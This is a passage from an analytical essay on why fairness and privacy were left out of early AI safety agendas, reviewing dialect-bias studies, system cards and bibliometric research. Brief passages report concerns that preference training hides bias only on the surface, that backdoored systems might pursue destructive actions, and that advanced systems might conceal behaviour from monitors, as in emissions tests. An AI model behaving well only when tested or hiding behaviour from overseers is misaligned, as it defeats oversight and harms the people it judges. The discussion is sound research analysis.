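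The contractors liked it. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 per cent of the time. To test for bias, Ouyang and colleagues used modified versions of two existing datasets, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which consist of pairs of similar sentences. A pair might differ only in whether a nurse is "he" or "she". If p is the first sentence's share of the probability that the model gives to the two together, the score for the pair is its entropy,

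H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A lower score means more bias. A model with no preference has p = 0.5 and gets the maximum score of 1, while a model that strongly prefers "she", with p = 0.9, scores about 0.47.

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure. When the researchers told it to be respectful, its entropy fell, so it appeared more biased. But entropy measures the strength of a preference and ignores its direction, so a model that strongly prefers "he" for the nurse also scores 0.47. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the instructed model seemed more certain of its outputs whether or not they were stereotypical. The tests therefore provide no evidence that alignment training made the model fairer, but they can't establish that it made the model more prejudiced.

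InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions, so its toxicity depended, roughly as one would expect, on what the prompt asked for. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Privacy entered the project as a matter of preparing data. Ouyang and colleagues removed personally identifiable information from customers' prompts before training on them.

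InstructGPT could thus count as better aligned overall while its bias scores stayed the same. Soon afterward, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic reported that a model's gender biases after preference training correlated very strongly with its biases before. They worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful biases that would emerge in subtler situations.

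### Prejudice about dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for such a situation. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their version compares a model's responses to tweets in African American English with its responses to translations into standard American English, without mentioning race in the prompt. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy".

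The researchers placed each text in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". For an adjective x and n pairs of matching texts, a simple measure of the association is

q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [P(x | African American English text i) / P(x | standard text i)].

A positive value means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 matched pairs, plus a second set of tweets with unrelated meanings, because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things. They tested 12 versions of five language models.

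All five models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. The researchers also asked the models to make hypothetical legal decisions. Given only a defendant's text, the models chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases respectively. Courts do not decide cases this way, so these figures measure the models' associations with the dialect and do not predict actual verdicts.

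Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained with human feedback, to see what preference training does. Favourability in the table is the average rating, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the adjectives most associated with African Americans.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability when the prompt names race | 0.22 | 1.05 | below 0.001 |
| Favourability when only dialect hints at race | −1.15 | −1.03 | 0.6 |
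| Strength of stereotypes when the prompt names race | 0.14 | −0.12 | below 0.05 |
| Strength of stereotypes when only dialect hints at race | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.3 |

The model became much more complimentary about African Americans when the prompt mentioned them, but its response to their dialect hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that preference training hides racism without removing it. The gap between the two favourability scores grew from about 1.4 to 2.1, but the whole increase came from the improvement in the first row, so the training did not make matters worse in this comparison. Hofmann and colleagues write at one point that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but the difference in the last row is too small to support that. A developer who tests only a model's statements about race may wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

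They offered a plausible explanation. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out of training data and train models to avoid it, but the common datasets for preference training contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The reward model may even reinforce the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often disfavoured texts close to African American English and were about 4 per cent less accurate on them on average.

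### Later tests of the claim

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 cannot isolate the effect of preference training, since the two commercial models may differ in other ways. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues avoided this problem by applying three methods of preference training to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and measuring its associations before and after. They trained it on Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

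None of the three methods changed the model's covert associations much, and neither did longer training, other preference datasets or a different starting model. After one of the methods, association scores in the matched pairs rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031, so scores for good and bad traits rose by similar amounts and the pattern stayed the same. Training the model to imitate sample answers before preference training made the associations even harder to change. Barnhart and colleagues also translated the preference data into African American English, which changed the scores somewhat but didn't remove the pattern.

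This is the best evidence that preference training leaves dialect prejudice unchanged, but it only partly confirms the earlier account. Llama 3's associations were less uniformly negative, linking African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. Its associations were also unfavourable when the prompt named race, so favourable statements about race did not mask its dialect prejudice, though that measurement is noisy because few words name a racial group. The experiments were also small by commercial standards. Barnhart and colleagues thought that Meta's own, much more extensive training had altered the model's biases, though apparently by introducing new ones.

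Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three models, from Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, that had all had training meant to discourage racist text. They asked each model to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models usually rated the standard English version of a tweet more favourably than the dialect version. The gap generally widened when the two versions appeared side by side, as they might when a model ranks job applicants. For DeepSeek's model, the average effect was about 52 per cent larger.

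Labelling the dialect in the prompt did not make the models' responses more careful. In side-by-side comparisons it often increased the gap, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to Hofmann's findings. But Hofmann and colleagues had named a racial group, not a dialect, and a model may have learned to be polite only about the former. Some of the largest gaps were for articulation and sophistication, and a model might produce part of these by marking down informal spelling, without inferring anything about the speaker.

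The researchers then tried to remove the bias by training Meta's model to give both versions of a tweet the same rating, but this did not work reliably. When the model saw one tweet at a time, the gaps shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. In side-by-side comparisons, they changed unpredictably.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the test to ten open models and to housing, where landlords have long judged callers by their speech. African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17 per cent on average. Nigerian Pidgin had a similar average effect but through different words, and "foreign" rose most when the model assessed a possible neighbour. Standard Nigerian English made negative adjectives less likely. The models therefore seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its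 speakers' presumed origin.

These effects are small, and Abdullah and Orji treated them cautiously. Replacing the dialect text with something trivial, such as whether a person likes red or blue, produced differences that were only modestly smaller. Pidgin also raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet", which is not a coherent stereotype. The Nigerian sentences came from a language model, although two native speakers checked them. The study is reasonable evidence that dialect associations are widespread in open models, but it did not compare models before and after training, so it cannot show that alignment hid these associations.

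Together, these studies provide strong evidence that preference training has little effect on prejudice about dialect. The claim that models actively hide contempt behind compliments fits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 well, but other models less clearly.

### Bias in system cards

Developers now publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it. A recent card from Anthropic still uses the 2021 term "harmlessness" in the title of a chapter, "Safeguards and harmlessness". The chapter covers tests on harmful requests, child safety and self-harm, along with three tests of bias: political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information.

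The third test belongs to the tradition of fairness research that the 2016 agenda cited, but the first uses the word "bias" in another sense. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its language model, calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". An even-handed model analyses opposing political views with the same depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 per cent for even-handedness, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 and well above Meta's Llama 4 at 66.

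Political balance is worth testing, since millions of people ask these systems about politics. But a model could treat every political party alike and still rate a tenant lower for writing in African American English. Fortune linked the companies' interest in political bias to the Trump administration's purchasing rules and to the business risk of public complaints. When a company makes fairness part of its safety tests, it can decide which kind of unfairness to test for, and its customers and the government in power may influence that choice more than the people the model disadvantages.

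Developers mostly set the conditions for stopping a release in their frontier safety frameworks, which are separate documents. Including a test in a safety chapter does not by itself mean that its result can stop a release.

### Whose terms?

Many ethics researchers wanted more than to see fairness and privacy added to safety tests. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson titled their 2023 piece in *Science* "AI safety on whose terms?". *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites it for the idea of "sociotechnical" safety, which treats a system as the technology together with the people and institutions around it. On this view, a good score on a bias benchmark does not settle questions of power, law and consent.

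InstructGPT illustrates the question of power. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values more broadly. They also found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the model's answers. This is evidence of agreement among people doing the same job for the same company, but it doesn't show whether a defendant or job applicant would agree with a model that somebody else uses to assess them.

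Hofmann and colleagues measured how dialect affects language models' decisions about jobs and criminal sentences, but added that using the models for such decisions is "inherently problematic". If they are right, a model with no dialect prejudice would still be unsuitable for sentencing, and certifying it as unbiased with a benchmark might make its use more likely. Abdullah and Orji pointed out that the law strongly protects against discrimination in housing, yet they knew of no guidelines that require developers to test for dialect prejudice before release.

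Consent is the hardest of the three to score. OpenAI showed users of its public testing page a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed, and it then removed personal details. An engineer can measure how many phone numbers the filter missed, but can't measure whether a notice on a web page amounts to permission.

These objections are a strong argument against developers treating their test results as conclusive. They are a much weaker argument against testing, because people who want to contest a system's use need evidence like what Hofmann and colleagues collected on dialect and ProPublica collected on COMPAS.

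### Does a wide label dilute the work on catastrophe?

The opposite worry is that once "safety" includes rudeness and stereotypes, the word no longer directs attention to the worst outcomes. If a company runs 100 safety tests, 95 on everyday harms and 5 on helping somebody build a biological weapon, a model that fails all 5 weapons tests can still score 95 per cent. A company could also spend its whole alignment budget on making a chatbot polite and truthfully report that it takes alignment seriously. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" had guarded against this with a scoring system that gave importance points only for reducing the risk of catastrophes.

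The researchers who widened the label conceded part of the objection. Ouyang and colleagues said one disadvantage of their approach was that it did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Askell and colleagues noted that some of the people most concerned about alignment expected extremely capable systems to need a different kind of work. They shared this concern, but thought it best to align current models first and study harder cases from there. They argued that failing to align current models would be a good reason to put more resources into alignment and to be more cautious about building larger systems.

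People who worry about catastrophe fear a system that behaves well when tested and badly in situations nobody thought to test. They have reason to care about dialect prejudice because it is a partial failure of this sort. GPT-3.5 passed the obvious test of racial bias but failed a less obvious one involving dialect. The comparison is limited because a statistical association with a dialect involves no plan to deceive. Still, dialect prejudice is a documented case in which standard alignment training improved the behaviour developers were looking at and left related behaviour unchanged.

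The figures for InstructGPT also make it doubtful that bias tests held back other alignment work. Training its largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. If work on catastrophic risk lacked resources, it had far more to gain from the 98 per cent of the computation that went into training GPT-3.

The part of the objection that still holds is about averages, and it applies equally to fairness. A combined score can hide a model's tendency to help with weapons or its prejudice against a minority, just as an average error rate can hide a higher rate for one group. Developers can avoid both problems by reporting each result separately and setting a minimum for each, without first agreeing on which results count as safety.

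### The case for a wide definition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made the fullest case for using the word "safety" broadly. Kasirzadeh had also co-written DeepMind's 2021 list of risks. They thought that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, could mislead the public about what the field does, and may turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

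They supported this with a systematic review. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 well-known works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". From the 2,666 search results and 117 additions, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the risk each addressed.

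The most common of the eight categories was noise and outliers, which covers errors caused by mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data. A lack of monitoring and mistakes in specifying what a system is for came next. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which includes agents that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, as practised in aviation and medicine. They did not want to diminish research on existential risk, and hoped a more inclusive field would bring it fresh perspectives.

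The review's method makes this conclusion more likely. Much of the work on existential risk appears in preprints, company reports and online forums, which the review mostly left out, as its authors acknowledged. It also included many papers on classification with noisy data because they use the word "robust", though their authors may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The review therefore shows that engineers have long studied many hazards of AI under words like "safe" and "robust", but it can't show what share of the people who call their field "AI safety" are thinking about extinction.

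The review also contains little about fairness and privacy, the two subjects that the agendas had set aside. Privacy appears in two of the categories, once as something that operators fail to monitor and once in connection with problems caused by careless data management. The review also includes methods for making a trained model forget data. Fairness has no category, and the discussion mentions bias only in passing. The search terms probably explain some of this. A paper on equalising a lender's error rates would have appeared in the database search only if its title, abstract or keywords also contained a word such as "safe" or "robust". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then removed papers that applied only to a particular use of AI, which would have excluded many studies of lending, hiring and sentencing.

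## What explains which concerns were taken in and which stayed out?

Four of the six people who wrote the 2016 agenda later co-wrote papers that treat discrimination as a failure of alignment, so indifference is a poor explanation for leaving fairness out. More plausible explanations are that fairness and privacy did not suit the authors' methods, that other fields were already handling them, or that the authors preferred neglected problems or more severe harms. Their community and its wish for other researchers' respect may also have shaped the list.

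In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed six related problems that lay outside their own agenda. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues included security and parts of abuse and transparency, but still left out fairness and privacy. Any explanation has to account for both the subjects that were added and those that were not. Six subjects and two papers are enough to refute a simple rule, but too few to measure how much each reason mattered.

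The aim of reducing harm can't fully explain which concerns were taken in, because it would have included all six subjects. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that the view that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems belongs to AI safety is in tension with how safety researchers talk about their field.

### Technical fit

An agenda for machine learning researchers will favour problems that they can define mathematically and test. That may be why Hendrycks and colleagues left out lawmaking, but it doesn't explain why they left out privacy, since differential privacy comes with a provable guarantee. They included defences against attackers even though they described these as "struggling to keep pace with attacks".

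They also took in problems that are much harder to define than either omitted subject. One is "value clarification", or building systems that help people find mistakes in their own goals. They suggested starting with a system that could score highly in a philosophy olympiad. One of the unsolved ethical questions they gave as a reason for such help is how to deal fairly with the economic effects of automation. The agenda therefore included a fairness question with no agreed answer but left out the kind of fairness that an auditor can measure.

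Fairness might have been left out because its criteria conflict, leaving engineers without a single target. That explanation fits privacy less well, because privacy researchers had largely settled on a definition.

### Separate fields

By 2021 fairness researchers had their own conference, and privacy researchers had several where they could publish. The authors may have left both subjects to the people already working on them. But security is an older field than machine learning safety and also has its own conferences.

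The existence of a separate field explains little about why the 2021 agenda left privacy out, because the agenda took in research on attacks that appeared at the same security conferences as the privacy research. In 2016, one computer security conference published both the paper on differential privacy by Abadi and colleagues and a study of attacks on face recognition. In 2017, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published both the paper on membership inference and a paper by Carlini and a co-author on fooling neural networks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the two papers on attacks inside their agenda and the two privacy papers in the list of areas that they support but don't cover.

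The explanation works better for fairness, whose researchers mostly published elsewhere. Even so, the existence of a separate field shows only that the authors could reasonably leave a subject out, not why they did.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence". One group handles fairness, another handles alignment, and each acknowledges the other without asking how their problems interact. The sentences of support in both agendas fit this description. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some benefit in the arrangement, because groups that disagree deeply can still form a broad coalition. The drawback is that nobody studies problems at the intersection, and each side may reinvent the other's tools. The term describes the outcome well but doesn't explain why the line was drawn between security and privacy.

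### Neglect

A crowded subject could still be taken in, even though a researcher who wants to make the most difference might avoid it. In their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues score each problem for neglectedness, giving the lowest score to any problem among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Adversarial robustness, the study of models that withstand deliberate attacks, got that score and still had its own section.

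They gave a reasonable defence of such choices. A popular subject can have neglected parts, such as robustness to unforeseen attacks, and newcomers may do more good on a popular problem that is ready for work than on one where everybody is stuck. But the same reasoning would have justified including privacy, because research on how much personal data large language models memorise was new in 2021 and one of the agenda's authors was leading it.

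Neglect wasn't a condition in 2016 either, since Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration and distributional shift, which were already well studied.

Neglect may still have mattered in combination with importance. If the authors weighed the two together, a crowded subject would have had to seem more important to be included, and fairness might have fallen short. The appendix can't confirm this because it scores only the problems that made the agenda. It also appears in a June 2022 revision, so the scores may describe the list better than they describe how the authors chose it.

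### Severity

Severity fits the 2021 agenda much better. For each subject they included, Hendrycks and colleagues described how a disaster could happen. On abuse, they warned that people might use machine learning to develop novel weapons or carry out cyberattacks. On security, they singled out backdoors that lead a system to pursue "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions". On transparency, they worried that advanced systems might hide their behaviour from the people monitoring them, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. They did not describe how a leaked phone number or a refused loan could lead to disaster.

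This explanation also predicts that they would take only the parts of abuse and transparency that bear on such disasters. Neglect and technical fit are much worse predictors of that selection.

Amodei and colleagues left autonomous weapons and malicious hackers off the 2016 list because neither is an accident, though both can do enormous harm, so severity does not explain the list. In their conclusion, they called small accidents "a very concrete threat", worth preventing for their own sake and because they could reduce public trust in the technology. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge. Fairness and privacy may therefore have been left out in 2016 and 2021 for different reasons. In 2016, they were omitted along with four other subjects, largely because of the focus on accidents. The 2021 omission needs a more specific explanation, because the authors had by then reconsidered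 the list.

How severe a concern seems also depends on which disasters people think of. Privacy failures could obviously lead to a very large disaster through mass surveillance, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recognised in 2022. The 2021 paper may have omitted this risk because it seemed unlikely, because there seemed to be little an engineer could do about it, or because nobody considered it.

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that such judgements depend on who makes them. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2023 considered machines smarter than humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that year that other issues would cease to matter if everyone were dead. Silva and Oduro reply that racism against Black people, which justified slavery and colonialism, has already been catastrophic.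 Hinton and Tegmark did not write either agenda, so their remarks show only that some prominent people reasoned this way.

### Boundary work and standing

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists mark off their field from others. Philosophers had long looked for a rule that separates science from non-science, but Gieryn asked what scientists say when they draw the line themselves and what they gain by it. They may win authority or money, exclude rivals, or protect their work from outside control.

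One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on experiment when he argued against the authority of religion, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he wanted to distinguish scientists from engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall chose between them according to which rival he was facing.

Amodei and colleagues distinguished their work from that of the "futurist community", describing some of that community's research as more philosophical and their own as empirical work on modern machine learning. They also warned that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and cited two computer scientists who had criticised the debate on superintelligence. Anyone who hoped to persuade machine learning researchers to take safety seriously had good reason to write this way, and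 could also have been sincere.

The line between accidents and fairness is a weaker example of excluding a subject to protect one's standing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" praised fairness research and did not claim to be more rigorous, and including a subject with its own theorems would have put little of the paper's standing at risk. Its title may have had more effect than its arguments, because it helped reserve the word "safety" for accidents, whether or not that was intended.

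A wish to look narrow and technical also does not explain the 2021 agenda well. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a philosophy olympiad for machines, which researchers worried mainly about their standing would be unlikely to propose. They also described their ideas for improving government and military decisions as "speculative".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the term "boundary work" to both the safety and ethics communities, whose members argue about who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics and which problems deserve funding. Gebru and her co-authors did boundary work from the ethics side in 2023 when they called talk of an AI apocalypse a fantasy.

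### Networks and funders

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe the people behind much of this research as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members draw on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

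The paper examines four activities that reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In its opening example, a student reads *Superintelligence*, joins an online forum, chooses a career in AI because of discussions there, and then builds language models while reading safety papers posted on the same forum. A group that recruits this way can come to share a view of which problems are urgent without anyone deciding to exclude other problems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers worried about extinction as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

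This account plausibly explains how a judgement about severity spreads, but it fits the timing of the two agendas poorly. Much of the expansion that Ahmed and her co-authors describe happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many new projects, and that money can't have influenced papers from 2016 and 2021. Their study was also meant to describe one community, and it did not compare that community in depth with AI ethics.

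The agendas' acknowledgements contain more direct evidence about funding. Amodei and colleagues disclose only one grant, from the Future of Life Institute to Christiano. That grant does little to explain why they left out privacy, because the institute's president had co-written the 2015 priorities, which included it. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose funding only for Hendrycks, who had fellowships from the Open Philanthropy Project and the National Science Foundation, an American government agency. Such fellowships support a student and are not usually tied to a particular paper.

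*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that money and scientific attention rarely coincided. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But companies have also funded a good deal of this research through salaries, which grant records would miss. Funders can also influence a field without paying for a particular paper, for example by deciding whose career continues.

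Personal contacts explain the omission of fairness better than the omission of privacy. Amodei and colleagues thanked 29 people for feedback or discussions, including Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, two philosophers prominent in effective altruism, and Jeff Dean and Peter Norvig of Google. None of the 29 had written any of the six works the paper cited on fairness, but one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written one of the two it cited on privacy. Carlini co-wrote the 2021 agenda, and the people thanked in it include Florian Tramèr, who had worked with him on extracting personal data from GPT-2. If contacts had decided which subjects were included, privacy would have been among the first.

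### Gebru and Torres on intellectual roots

In another *First Monday* paper, from 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities at or above human level, back to eugenics. DAIR's web page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, presents it as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or life spread across space. The others are effective altruism, longtermism, and rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning.

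Silva and Oduro draw on this history to argue that the movements inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and intelligence and combined them with a promise of utopia and a threat of apocalypse. They conclude that racism against Black people falls outside the scope of safety research because of the field's intellectual roots. That goes further than Gebru and Torres's central claim, which is about why people are racing to build AGI. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, adds that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

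Critics have replied that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, ridicules judging ideas by their origins, comparing it to calling somebody a eugenicist because a great-great-grandfather was one. The critics are right, since Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the correlation statistics that fairness researchers use to measure discrimination. Whether advanced AI could kill a large number of people depends on the technology and how people use it, not on what the first transhumanists believed.

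The objection is weaker against a claim about causes, because where a group's ideas came from may help explain why it studied one harm and ignored another. But a causal claim needs evidence that the ideas reached the authors and changed what they wrote. The names in the acknowledgements show some contact with effective altruists and longtermists, but not that any author held the eugenicists' views or that those views affected the treatment of fairness.

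In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label draws attention to assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For example, Marc Andreessen wants to speed AI up and Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop it, but both expect it to transform the world. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs the label covers as holding them all, although an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space.

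Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it for the sake of people alive today, and needs no theory about future generations. This argument is the best reply to Gebru and Torres because it explains the attention to catastrophe without relying on the history they give.

The claim that philosophy hardly affected which concerns were taken in goes a little too far. The importance scores by Hendrycks and colleagues give extra weight to permanent catastrophes. Almost anyone would consider extinction worse than a recoverable disaster, if only because more people die. But how much permanence itself matters depends on how much one values the distant future, which is a moral question.

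The argument from eugenics also explains the omissions poorly. It might predict a lack of interest in racial discrimination, but it offers no clear reason to leave out privacy. It is also hard to reconcile with the later work of two of the 2016 authors, Amodei and Olah, who put "not discriminatory" first among the requirements for a harmless assistant. A critic could answer that such requirements are superficial, and the studies of dialect prejudice lend this some support. If ancestry counts against safety research, it must also count against AI ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, citing criticism that AI ethics inherited Western philosophy's habit of treating one kind of person as the model for all.

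### What evidence would separate the remaining explanations

Severity best explains the 2021 choices, and a definition limited to accidents explains most of the 2016 ones. Technical fit, separate fields and neglect don't explain the choices on their own, though any of them may have made it easier to leave concerns out. The published record can't show whether severity or community drove the choices, because the authors may have got their sense of what counts as severe from their community. It also can't show how much a wish for standing contributed to the narrow 2016 definition.

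Private documents could do more, because the explanations predict different things about them.

| Evidence | If severity decided | If the community decided | If standing decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early drafts | A passage on bias or data leaks that the authors cut because they saw no route to catastrophe | No sign that anyone had considered either subject | A broader draft that became narrower and more technical |
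| Correspondence | Arguments about how large or lasting the harms could be | Suggestions for topics mostly from people who shared the authors' concerns | Worries about how machine learning researchers would react |

The authors' recollections would be useful but less reliable, since the later quarrel gives them reason to remember their motives favourably. Narrow questions would help. Schulman and Steinhardt, who worked on both papers, could say whether they went through the 2016 list item by item in 2021 or mostly carried its wording over. Carlini could say whether anybody proposed a section on memorised personal data. If so, the others' reason for refusing it would be better evidence than anything in the published papers.

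## What do publications and institutions show about the separation today?

Published papers can show how separate fairness and privacy research now is from safety research, though they can't reveal the thinking behind the two agendas. Three research teams have counted papers, and a fourth has asked experts which problems deserve funding. All four first had to decide what counts as safety, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

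### How often do papers discuss the other field?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics half contains every paper since 2018 from two conferences, AIES and FAccT (formerly FAT\*). No peer-reviewed conference is devoted entirely to safety, so they built the safety half by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to the collection from their earlier review.

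A language model then read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measures how far it brings their concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so papers fall into four modes according to whether each score is high or low.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
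|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

(The first row is what remains after subtracting the other three.)

A confrontational paper rejects the other field's framing, for example by arguing that fears of losing control over AI depend on systems working better than real ones do. A bridging paper takes the disagreements seriously and looks for problems the fields share. Both kinds are rare, since 95.4 per cent of papers across the two fields fall under disengagement.

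That number sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring rule counts a paper as disengaged if it simply doesn't mention the other field. A paper on a faster way to equalise a lender's error rates has no particular reason to discuss agents that resist being switched off. Papers that mention the other field only in passing also count as disengaged, including 34 per cent of safety papers and 21 per cent of ethics papers. The study also doesn't compare these results with other pairs of neighbouring fields. If 95 per cent of privacy papers ignored fairness too, the figure would be weak evidence of a quarrel between safety and ethics.

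The scores are also rather uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves and compared the results with the model's, using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62, but agreement reached that way is not an independent check.

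They also looked at only 100 of the roughly 3,360 papers that the model had initially classified as disengaged. If 1 per cent of those 3,360 classifications were wrong, about 34 more papers would join the 163 in the rarer modes. The headline result would hardly change, but the number of papers that don't ignore the other field would grow by about a fifth.

### Does "we strongly support" count as coexistence?

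The statements of support in the 2016 and 2021 agendas fit the everyday sense of compartmentalised coexistence, but they would probably count as disengagement under the scoring rule. Coexistence requires an integration score of at least 3, and to get that score a paper must argue explicitly that the two fields' concerns are connected and show how one problem belongs to both. Neither agenda did this. Critch's 2020 argument that fairness research prepares society to govern dangerous AI would score much higher and might well count as bridging.

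So the measured category of coexistence is more demanding than the phrase suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 72 papers in it.

### Where do the two fields meet?

Papers that engage with the other field mostly do so on the subject of values. Methods for learning what people want, which the classification counts as safety work, appear in 25 per cent of bridging papers and 38 per cent of confrontational papers, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Bridging papers use these methods to examine whose values a system should have. Confrontational papers tend to express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into one target.

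None of the 91 bridging or confrontational papers addressed robustness to attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. Papers in the three rarer modes were somewhat more likely than disengaged papers to discuss discrimination as a risk, but less likely to offer methods for reducing it (18 to 25 per cent, against 30). Those individual differences could be due to chance because the groups are small.

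This separation is unfortunate because safeguards can interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone. An engineer who treats robustness as a safety problem but leaves privacy to others could easily run into that conflict unexpectedly.

### Who writes papers together?

Roytburg and Miller studied people rather than texts. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5 per cent as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

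Their best-known result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. They describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be right. A joint paper counts towards both people's records, so someone who has written only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers. If the collaborations were all between such people, the figure would be 100 per cent.

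The published percentages show what probably happened. Safety authors worked with their own side 73.5 per cent of the time and ethics authors 68.2 per cent. For every 100 safety–safety collaborations, the first figure implies 36 across the fields, and the second then implies 77 between ethics authors. The overall share within one field is

(100 + 77)/(100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83%,

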